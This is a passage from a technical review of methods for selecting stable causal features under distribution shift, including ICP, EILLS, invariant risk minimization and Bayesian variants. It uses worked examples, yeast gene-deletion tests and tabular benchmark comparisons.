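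The theorem covers the worst case, so real data sets may be easier. The causal Dantzig and anchor regression avoid the search by making extra assumptions. Assuming that there are few causes shrinks the search but can still leave too many sets to test. With 1,000 features and exactly four causes, there are about 41 billion candidate sets.

### A penalty on unstable features

Gu and colleagues propose a regression that avoids the full search by minimizing

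½ × average squared error + γ × (v1|w1| + … + vp|wp|).

This is a lasso with a different penalty for each feature. To find vj, the analyst takes each set of at most k features that contains Xj and uses it to fit one model to the pooled data and a separate model to each environment. The root-mean-square gap between the pooled and separate predictions measures how unstable the set is, and vj is the smallest gap among these sets.

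In the running example with k = 1, vj is 0 for X1 and N, and 1.43 for Z. As γ rises from 0 to 0.175, the weight on Z falls steadily from 0.099 to exactly zero, and the weight on X1 returns to 1. An analyst who expects only moderate changes in Z can choose a γ below 0.175, which keeps some weight on Z.

The method recovers the causal weights if each direct cause belongs to some invariant set small enough to be tested, and if every set containing an endogenously spurious feature has weights that change between environments. If the maximum set size is too small, the method can therefore penalize a true cause. In the earlier model B = A + k, Y = A + B + e (where k and e are noise terms), B's weight on its own changes from 1.5 to 1.2 between environments, so testing only single features penalizes B. With γ = 5, its weight in the final fit is about 0.5 instead of 1. Allowing sets of two features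 solves this, because {A, B} is invariant, but it requires 210 fits per environment for 20 features and about 500,000 for 1,000 features.

N gets no penalty because it is unrelated to Y in both environments, so the relation doesn't change. For data with many features, Gu and colleagues add an ordinary lasso penalty, equally strong for every feature, to remove features like N.

### Screening and greedy search

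A simpler approach is to shorten the list of features before running ICP. Nguyen and Sabuncu pick ten features with boosting, which builds up a regression in small steps, and then run ICP on those. The screening step can keep both Z and N, since ICP can remove them afterwards, but it must not drop a direct cause. ICP's guarantee requires testing the full set of direct causes, so the probability of selecting a non-cause is at most α plus the probability that screening drops a direct cause.

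Nguyen and Sabuncu also propose MMSE-ICP, which considers the accepted sets that contain no smaller accepted set and selects the one with the lowest squared error, instead of taking an intersection. In the earlier example where {C} and {A, B} both pass and ICP selects nothing, MMSE-ICP selects C, which predicts Y better because it depends on noise as well as on its causes, A and B. With perfect tests and no hidden common causes, MMSE-ICP finds all the direct causes as long as the environments affect each of them, even indirectly. It also removes both Z and N in the running example, because any accepted set that contains either one also contains the smaller accepted set {X1}.

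However, the coverage guarantee no longer applies. Suppose Z followed Y closely and g barely changed between environments. The test might then wrongly accept {Z}, and Z might predict Y better than X1 does. In that case, MMSE-ICP would select Z, whereas ICP would select nothing if both {X1} and {Z} passed.

MMSE-ICP is as slow as ICP, so Nguyen and Sabuncu also offer a greedy version, fastICP. It works in two stages:

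1. Start with all the features. While the set fails the invariance test, remove up to two features at a time, choosing the removal that brings the set closest to passing.
2. Remove one feature at a time as long as some smaller set still passes, choosing the passing set with the lowest error.

With 21 features, fastICP took 0.4 seconds. It starts from the full set, but can still reach {X1} if Method II wrongly accepts a set like {X1, Z, N}, as it often does in small samples. fastICP usually drops N first, because removing N reduces accuracy the least. It then drops Z, because {X1} also passes the test, and stops.

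In simulations with 100 features, fastICP did better on dense graphs. In those graphs, an average of about 27 variables were direct causes of Y, direct effects of Y or other causes of those effects, so screening down to ten lost many causes. On the yeast data, 20 of fastICP's 30 most confident predictions were correct, more than for ICP or MMSE-ICP. A prediction that one gene causes another counted as correct if deleting the first moved the second's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range, so an indirect effect could also count. Nguyen and Sabuncu acknowledge that some cases may need larger removals, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of features removed at once.

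### Environment invariant linear least squares

Fan and colleagues replace the tests with a single quantity to minimize. Their method, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), minimizes

average squared error + γJ,

where J adds up one term for each feature with a non-zero weight. The term is the square of the average product of the residual and the feature, averaged over the environments. If the weights are the least-squares weights for those features in every environment, each product averages zero and J is zero.

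In the running example, X1 alone has an error of 1 and J = 0. The pooled fit has an error of 0.975 but J = 0.481, because its residual is positively related to Z in Environment 1 and negatively in Environment 2. When γ is above about 0.055, no predictor that uses Z does better than X1 alone. Shrinking the weight on Z doesn't avoid the penalty unless the weight reaches exactly zero. With a weight of 1 on X1 and a very small weight on Z, J is still 0.625.

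The squared error in the formula is necessary because a predictor with no features also has J = 0. In one simulated data set with 12 features, three of them direct causes, EILLS kept all three causes and removed all three unstable effects for γ between 15 and 3,000. Above about 4,000, the penalty outweighed the squared error and favoured keeping only one of the causes.

EILLS kept an irrelevant feature in the same simulation because J does not reliably remove such features. Including an irrelevant feature such as N slightly lowers the average squared error and slightly changes J, both by chance. Both changes shrink in proportion to 1/n, so which one is larger still depends on chance even with more data. Fan and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty λ for each feature used. With 1,000 cases in the running example, including N lowers the error by about 0.001 on average and including X1 lowers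 it by 2.5, so a wide range of penalties would remove N and keep X1. Fan and colleagues prove that, with suitable γ and λ and enough data, EILLS selects exactly the direct causes with high probability, provided the environments change the weights of every set that contains an endogenously spurious feature.

The table compares the methods on the four versions of the running example from the section on choosing environments, assuming unlimited data, perfect tests and a small penalty λ. By convention, ICP selects nothing when every set fails.

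| What changes | ICP | MMSE-ICP and fastICP | EILLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and g | X1 | X1 | X1 |
| X1 only | X1 | X1 | X1 and Z |
| g only | Nothing | Nothing | X1 |
| X1, g and the noise in Y | Nothing | Nothing | X1 |

EILLS finds X1 in the last two rows because it selects the more accurate of two invariant sets and does not require the residual variance to stay the same. In the second row, selecting for accuracy leads it to keep Z, as the validation rule did.

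Ignoring the residual variance can also hide a difference that matters. Fan and colleagues give an example in which X1 and the noise in Y each have variance 0.5, and g is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. Regressing Y on Z alone gives a slope of 0.4 in both environments and an average squared error of 0.5, the same error as for X1, so EILLS cannot distinguish X1 from Z. A test that compared residual variances would reject {Z}, because its residual variance is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second.

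Fan and colleagues, who developed EILLS, compared it with ICP, anchor regression and invariant risk minimization on the same 12-feature model. Only EILLS approached the true weights as the data grew, although the researchers used the best settings in hindsight for the other methods. ICP still missed causes with 1,000 cases per environment. The comparison covers only one model, which Fan and colleagues chose themselves.

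Finding the exact minimum of the EILLS formula still requires a search that grows exponentially with the number of features. To avoid this search, Fan and colleagues replaced the choice to include or exclude each feature with a random switch that gradient descent can adjust, and they tried this with 70 features. However, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

### The neural extension, FAIR

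*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to nonlinear relationships. Its method, FAIR, trains a predictor together with one opponent for each environment. Each opponent learns to predict the predictor's errors from the same features the predictor uses. The predictor minimizes its error plus γ times the opponents' success.

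If the opponents are flexible enough, their success equals half the mean squared gap between the predictor and each environment's best predictor from the same features. In the running example with normal variables, the opponent in Environment 1 could reduce the pooled fit's error from 0.836 to 0.5, so the pooled fit gets a large penalty. If the predictor is X1, the opponents cannot reduce its error.

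FAIR uses the same kind of random switches as EILLS, so it too can miss the minimum. A large enough γ removes features like Z. For features like N, Gu and colleagues recommend applying a standard variable-selection method afterwards.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an earlier attempt to learn invariant predictors without testing subsets. The original aim was to find a representation of the data, such as the output of a neural network, for which one final predictor is the best possible in every environment at once. Solving this directly is difficult, so they proposed a practical version called IRMv1. It asks only whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would reduce the error in some environment. For squared error, the penalty is

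λ × the sum over environments of (2 × average of (Y − Ŷ)Ŷ)².

The IRMv1 penalty gives only one condition per environment, however many features there are, and a predictor can satisfy it without being invariant. Suppose X1 has variance 0.5 in both environments of the running example, and g is 1 in one and 0.5 in the other. The predictor 0.972X1 + 0.235Z and X1 alone then both have zero penalty in each environment, but the first has an average error of 0.75 and the second an average error of 1. IRMv1 therefore selects a predictor that uses Z, however large λ is, and do(Z = 100) adds about 550 to the first predictor's squared error. EILLS checks the residual against each feature separately, so it would penalize this predictor. A third environment with another value of g would usually rule it out for IRMv1 too. Fan and colleagues note that the theory for IRM requires at least as many environments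 as features, which they consider impractical.

The IRMv1 penalty has almost no effect on irrelevant features. For the predictor X1 + νN, the average of (Y − Ŷ)Ŷ is −ν² times the variance of N. With ν = 0.02, a typical chance weight from 1,000 cases, the penalty is about 0.00001λ. It also flattens as ν approaches zero, so nothing pushes the weight to exactly zero. The lasso penalty, by contrast, pushes equally hard on small and large weights.

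According to Patel's summary of the later research on IRM, the practical penalty may fail to capture the intended invariance, the method performs worse when its assumptions don't hold, and other researchers often could not reproduce its gains over ordinary training.

### Bayesian versions

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, give each set of features a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. They fit each set once to the pooled data and once to each environment. The posterior probability of the set is then proportional to

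prior probability × the product over all cases of (pooled density of Y / density of Y in its own environment).

The pooled and separate fits agree for an invariant set, so the product stays close to 1, but for any other set it shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. With 100 cases from each environment of the running example, equal prior probabilities and normal variables, {X1, Z} is roughly 10¹⁹ times less probable than {X1}, but Method II usually fails to reject {X1, Z} in samples of this size.

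The theorem that the posterior concentrates on the right set assumes that only one set is invariant, but in the running example both {X1} and {X1, N} are. They share the probability however much data there is, and the probability that N is included is typically somewhat below 50%. A prior that favours small sets would reduce N's probability, but only by a fixed factor.

Calculating all the probabilities still means going through every subset. For larger problems, Wu and colleagues approximate the posterior with a separate inclusion probability for each feature and adjust these by gradient ascent. They ran this version on all 6,169 features of a gene data set and report that it was more accurate than existing methods in simulations with 450 features. They first had to cut the list to ten features for the other methods, so the comparison partly measures the screening. Because the approximation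 treats the features as independent, it cannot represent a case where the data support either C alone or A and B together.

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (BEIR) treats each feature as either a cause of Y, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or an effect of Y, with a separate coefficient in each environment. To keep the calculation manageable, the fitted model assumes that the causes are independent of one another and that, once Y is known, the effects are independent of the causes. Both assumptions hold in the running example, but they would often fail in real data.

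N fits either role equally well with coefficients of zero, so its classification depends on the prior. Treating N as a cause takes only one coefficient, which can make that role more probable. With two environments, equal starting odds and a prior variance of 10 for every coefficient, the paper's formula for a simplified case gives odds of about 3 to 1 that N is a cause. An extended version, BEIR+, therefore runs a second selection step on the features that BEIR classifies as causes.

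### Patel's comparison with 1,000 features

Patel compared several methods on simulated models with 1,000 features, four of them direct causes, and five environments. The table gives averages over eight runs with 2,000 samples. Patel's own method, kernel ICP, screens the features down to ten and then applies a nonlinear invariance test to subsets of those ten.

| Method | Share of causes found | Non-causes selected per run |
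|---|---|---|
| Pooled lasso | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Patel's screening step alone, top four features | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Kernel ICP, smallest accepted set | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Linear ICP | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kernel ICP, intersection | 0.41 | 0 |
| IRMv1 | 0 | 4.00 |

Pooled lasso found every cause but also selected six other features in each run. Each model contained only three direct effects of Y, so at least three of the extra features were neither causes nor direct effects. Increasing the sample size from 250 to 2,000 did not change the overlap between the lasso's selection and the true causes.

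Linear ICP never selected a non-cause and found half of the causes on average. Its average precision, the share of selected features that are causes, was also 0.50. This suggests that it found all four causes in four runs and selected nothing in the other four, with empty selections counted as zero precision.

Kernel ICP lost some causes before any invariance test because Patel's screening step kept only 84% of them. The rest of the shortfall came from the tests, which became much more reliable with more data. With 500 samples, the test accepted an average of 25 of the 210 four-feature sets and 0.8 of the ten single features, so the intersection of the accepted sets was empty. With 2,000 samples, it accepted 4 of the 210 four-feature sets and none of the single features.

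With only eight runs, the small differences in the middle of the table mean little, but pooled lasso and linear ICP differ greatly. The lasso selects six extra features, which makes its predictor vulnerable to interventions on them. Linear ICP selects nothing in some runs, and the resulting predictor is vulnerable to interventions on the real causes.

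## Whether stable features predict better on real data

Removing unstable features should help most when an experimenter fixes the value of one of them. In yeast experiments, deleting a gene fixes its activity, and searching for invariant features has worked fairly well on the resulting data. In most other comparisons on real data, the environments are groups of people, such as the residents of different states, and predictors that use every available feature usually do better than those that use only the stable ones.

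### Yeast strains with one gene deleted

The yeast data record the activity of 6,170 genes in unmodified yeast and in strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues used them to test whether the genes that ICP selects are causes. If ICP selected gene A as a cause of gene B, they could check whether B's activity changed in the strain that lacks A.

A fair check requires keeping that strain out of the training data, so Peters and colleagues split the deletion strains into three blocks, ran ICP with two and checked its selections against the third. Boosting picked ten candidate causes for each target, and ICP tested sets of at most three. The researchers kept only results where ICP selected a single gene, because checking a larger selection could require deleting several genes at once.

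A random guess is right about 9.2% of the time, because that share of pairs meets the standard used in the fastICP comparison (the deletion moves the target into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range). Eight of ICP's selections could be checked against the data, and six were correct. The other methods in the table don't measure significance, so Peters and colleagues took the eight pairs that each method ranked highest. GIES and IDA estimate a causal graph before ranking the effects.

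| Method | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| ICP, Method I | 6 |
| ICP, Method II | 6 |
| GIES | 2 |
| IDA | 2 |
| Correlation in the pooled data | 2 |
| Correlation in unmodified yeast | 1 |

If the pairs were independent, random guessing would get six or more of the eight right only about once in 70,000 attempts. The success rate is much less certain, since six out of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 97%. It also depends on the settings. When Peters and colleagues lowered the p-value required of the best-fitting set from 0.1 to 0.01, Method II made 21 selections and nine were correct, a lower rate but still far above chance.

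Wu and colleagues repeated the test with their Bayesian method, using five held-out blocks and no screening step. They report high precision and moderate recall. In their worked example, deleting the gene YMR104C moved YMR103C outside its usual range, as predicted. The two genes are neighbours on the same chromosome, as their names indicate, so the deletion may have disturbed YMR103C directly rather than through normal regulation. Peters and colleagues also warn that a deletion can change other parts of the network.

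Identifying a cause correctly does not guarantee an accurate prediction, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues measured prediction error on the same data. For each target, they used the lasso to pick ten genes as features. They then held out the strain that lacked one of those ten, used the remaining data to choose an invariant set, and predicted the target's activity in the held-out strain.

In 39 of the test problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target. Pooled least squares on all ten genes predicted well in these problems, and the target's average was a poor prediction. In another 269 problems, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but did not affect it. There, the average did comparatively well and pooled least squares did badly. Predicting from the invariant set gave reasonable errors in both groups, similar to those of a predictor that left out the deleted gene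 exactly when it was not a cause. In the 269 non-causal problems, it also made fewer severe mistakes than pooled least squares, for every ratio of squared errors used to define "severe".

This is good evidence that testing for invariance can remove a dangerous feature before anyone intervenes on it. But Rojas-Carulla and colleagues sorted the problems using the criterion of Peters and colleagues, which depends on the target's activity after the same deletion. The 269 non-causal problems are therefore mostly ones in which the target stayed within its usual range, so predicting the average was bound to look good. Their box plots also leave out the outliers, even though the largest errors matter most for a method meant to limit the worst-case error.

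The same method did no better or worse than pooling on School, a standard benchmark. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suspect that its environments differ too little for invariance to matter.

### Sixteen tasks with natural shifts

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared feature sets on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The environments were existing groups, such as racial groups in the diabetes task.

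Nobody knows the true direct causes in these tasks, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner. They used three labels:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue. For diabetes, these include education and past smoking.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Obesity is an example, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
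- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes.

The strict list of causal features contains only four of the 25 features for diabetes and five of the 7,491 for hospital mortality.

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. They selected models by accuracy on held-out cases from the training environments, so the new environments did not influence the choice. In all 16 tasks, using all the features gave the highest accuracy in both the training and new environments, up to error bars. The table gives their other main results.

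| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Arguably causal features at least as accurate as causal features | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features essentially predict the commonest outcome | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy falls significantly less in new environments with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy falls about equally with all features and with arguably causal features | 15 of 16 |
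| Adding anti-causal features improves accuracy in new environments | 5 of 5 |

The last row is the most surprising, because anti-causal features are effects of the target, like Z in the running example. On their own, they predicted no better than a constant in the training environments and did extremely badly in new environments in two of the five tasks. Adding them to the causal features still improved predictions, much as adding Z to X1 does within one environment.

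Nastl and Hardt also tried five methods designed to find invariant relations, including invariant risk minimization, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. ICP selected features in only one of six tasks, and those features predicted no better than the ones Nastl and Hardt had chosen. The PC algorithm, which infers causes from patterns of independence, selected features in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it chose the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

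Mislabelling a few features as causal or non-causal does not seem to explain the results. Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each task. Almost no subset clearly beat the full set. The exceptions, which Nastl and Hardt could not explain, all came from the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tests. This skill obviously affects the answer, so the exceptions don't favour causal features either.

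They do suggest why using every feature works so well in general. Suppose the environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the chance of each outcome given all the features is the same everywhere. Then the best classifier is also the same everywhere, and a flexible model trained on all the features can come close to it. In ICP's terms, the full set of features is invariant, even if it includes effects of the target, so no features need to be removed to make the predictor stable.

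*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a similar pattern in predicting patients' outcomes. A model restricted to causal variables predicted accurately on data outside the training distribution, but a version fine-tuned on all the variables did even better.

### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the features labelled causal were often unstable. They re-examined three tasks in which training on all features had the largest advantage, using plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the target changes between environments.

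In the income task, place of birth and race had large changes, even though Nastl and Hardt had labelled both causal. The same was true of age and two disability indicators in a task about public health insurance. Many of the features outside both causal lists had little or no change. A predictor that uses all the features benefits from these stable relations, so its advantage is not surprising. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some labels are wrong or there are hidden common causes.

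Comparing features one at a time can also make a true cause look unstable. In the earlier model B = A + k, Y = A + B + e, B is a direct cause of Y, but its weight when Y is regressed on B alone changes with the variance of k. A large change in a single feature's weight therefore does not show that the feature's label is wrong.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s(b₁r₁ + … + bₘrₘ) + noise,

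where x is the "causal" feature and the r's are the "non-causal" ones. In training, s is 1. If s stays at 1 in the test, a regression on all the features does better than one on x alone. If s becomes −1, x alone does better. For example, with a single r that is independent of x, b = 1 and all variances equal to 1, the regression on all features has a squared error of 1 in the first case and 5 in the second, while x alone has an error of 2 in both.

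The labels in this simulation are misleading. The r's appear in the equation for y, so they are direct causes of y, and changing s changes that equation. The simulation shows that a feature is harmful when its relation to the target reverses, but it does not show that non-causal features should be dropped. The running example illustrates that point better. The predictor 0.5X1 + 0.5Z has an error of 0.5 in Environment 1. If only g changes, from 1 to −1, the error rises to 3.5, while X1 alone has an error of 1 in both cases.

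Their other arguments are stronger. Causal features may be recorded so noisily that they predict poorly, while effects of the target, such as the symptoms of an illness, may give a clear signal. A relation that could break elsewhere may still hold in every environment that a study includes.

### Hidden causes that shift

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) attributes the results to hidden common causes whose distributions differ between environments. A non-causal feature can then improve prediction because it carries information about the hidden cause.

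They tested five methods on tasks that Nastl and Hardt had also used, and the table gives each method's average percentage of correct predictions in new environments. XGBoost is boosting with decision trees, group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training group, and VREx penalizes differences in error between environments.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
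|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For XGBoost, going from the causal to the arguably causal features adds 6.8 percentage points, while adding the remaining features gains only another 0.3. Three of the five methods do slightly better without them. These averages come from random rather than tuned settings of each method, so small differences mean little. Still, the table suggests that the strict causal lists did badly mainly because they left out useful, plausibly causal features, and much less because they left out non-causal ones.

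Reddy and colleagues also introduce a "sign consistency" score, which is how often a measure of information changes in the helpful direction when adding features improves accuracy. "Sign" refers to the direction of change, not to whether a feature's weight is positive or negative. For the information that the features give about the target within each environment, the score is 0.89 for XGBoost and between 0.64 and 0.78 for the other methods. Some of this agreement is automatic, because adding features cannot reduce the information they jointly contain.

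Their theory has a more serious problem. They claim that, when a hidden common cause shifts, the information that a prediction gives about the target equals

information from the features within each environment − information that the prediction leaves unused.

This is not true in general. Suppose a hidden variable H is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, X equals H, and Y equals X times H. Nothing varies within either environment, so the formula gives zero. But Y always equals X, so X predicts Y perfectly.

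Some of the measurements are also impossible as stated. To show that hidden causes shift in real data, Reddy and colleagues estimate how much information the environment adds about the target once the features are known. For a yes-or-no target, this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit, but their estimates for seven of eight tasks lie between 1.88 and 2.13. These estimates are therefore not good evidence that hidden causes shift in these tasks, although the causes may well do so.

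The basic idea is still sound, as a small extension of an earlier model shows. Let X1 = H + k and Y = X1 + H + e, where H is hidden, and let P = H + u be a feature that neither causes Y nor results from it. H, k, e and u each have variance 1. With unlimited data from one environment, least squares gives the predictor 1.5X1 if it uses X1 alone, and (4/3)X1 + (1/3)P if it uses both features. The table gives the squared errors of both predictors in three new environments.

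| New environment | X1 alone | X1 and P |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| The mean of H rises by 3 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Someone sets P to 10 | 1.50 | 12.67 |

Including P makes the predictor more robust when the hidden cause shifts but much less robust when someone sets P directly, so both sides of the debate can be right about the same feature.

XGBoost, the most accurate method in the comparison, uses boosting. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that boosting handles shifts in hidden causes better than methods designed for new environments.

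### How far the results conflict

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings are consistent with the theory but suggest that real tabular data rarely meets its assumptions. The worst-case theorems require the target's equation to stay the same across environments, and the causal version also requires the features to include every direct cause. In the food-stamp task, the environments are US states with different eligibility rules. The same household may qualify in one state but not in another, so even a complete list of its characteristics would not be an invariant set. Such changes may also help explain why ICP selected no features in most of the tasks.

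The type of shift also matters. Differences between populations tend to change many features moderately, whereas deleting a gene pushes one feature far outside its usual range. In their simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in new environments only after a strong shift. This agrees with the earlier calculations, in which keeping some weight on Z lowered the error when the shift was limited.

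Accuracy also hides the errors that a hard intervention causes. Suppose one case in a thousand in the running example has Z set to 100. The pooled fit's average squared error rises from 0.975 to 1.073, which is worse than the error from using X1 alone. In a classification task, those cases could lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, however far someone moved the feature, and a benchmark that reports accuracy over all new cases together could easily miss so small a drop.

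Judging methods by their worst-group error instead of their average error can change their ranking. Ordinary prediction from all the features came last in the earlier Alzheimer's comparison, which used the largest error in any test group. ICP came last in the bike-rental comparison, which used average error. The two comparisons also used different data sets, so the error measure is only one possible reason the rankings differ.

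Using every correlation can also backfire under natural shifts. *CAFE* (2026) presents a method that uses approximate causal structure to guide the construction of new features. In tests that changed the features but not the mechanism behind the target, the strongest correlation-based methods lost three to four times as much performance as this method did. On census data, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its performance when the data shifted from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, the features that a rival method constructed from correlations did worse than the original features. But the CAFE method uses causal structure as a preference, not as a strict rule for excluding non-causal features, so its success does not support the strict lists that Nastl and Hardt tested.

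*Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction* (2026) includes a test much closer to the running example, though with simulated data. The task is to predict Y in a chain of three variables after an intervention changes how Y affects Z. XGBoost and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, both became less accurate, while a model that learns the causal order remained fairly accurate. The paper also uses data from real interventions on cells, but there it compares the inferred causal orders, not the prediction errors.

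Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems where causal methods might help on real data: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. The second is closer to a hard intervention than a move between states, because new software can change what the records contain without changing the patients' health.
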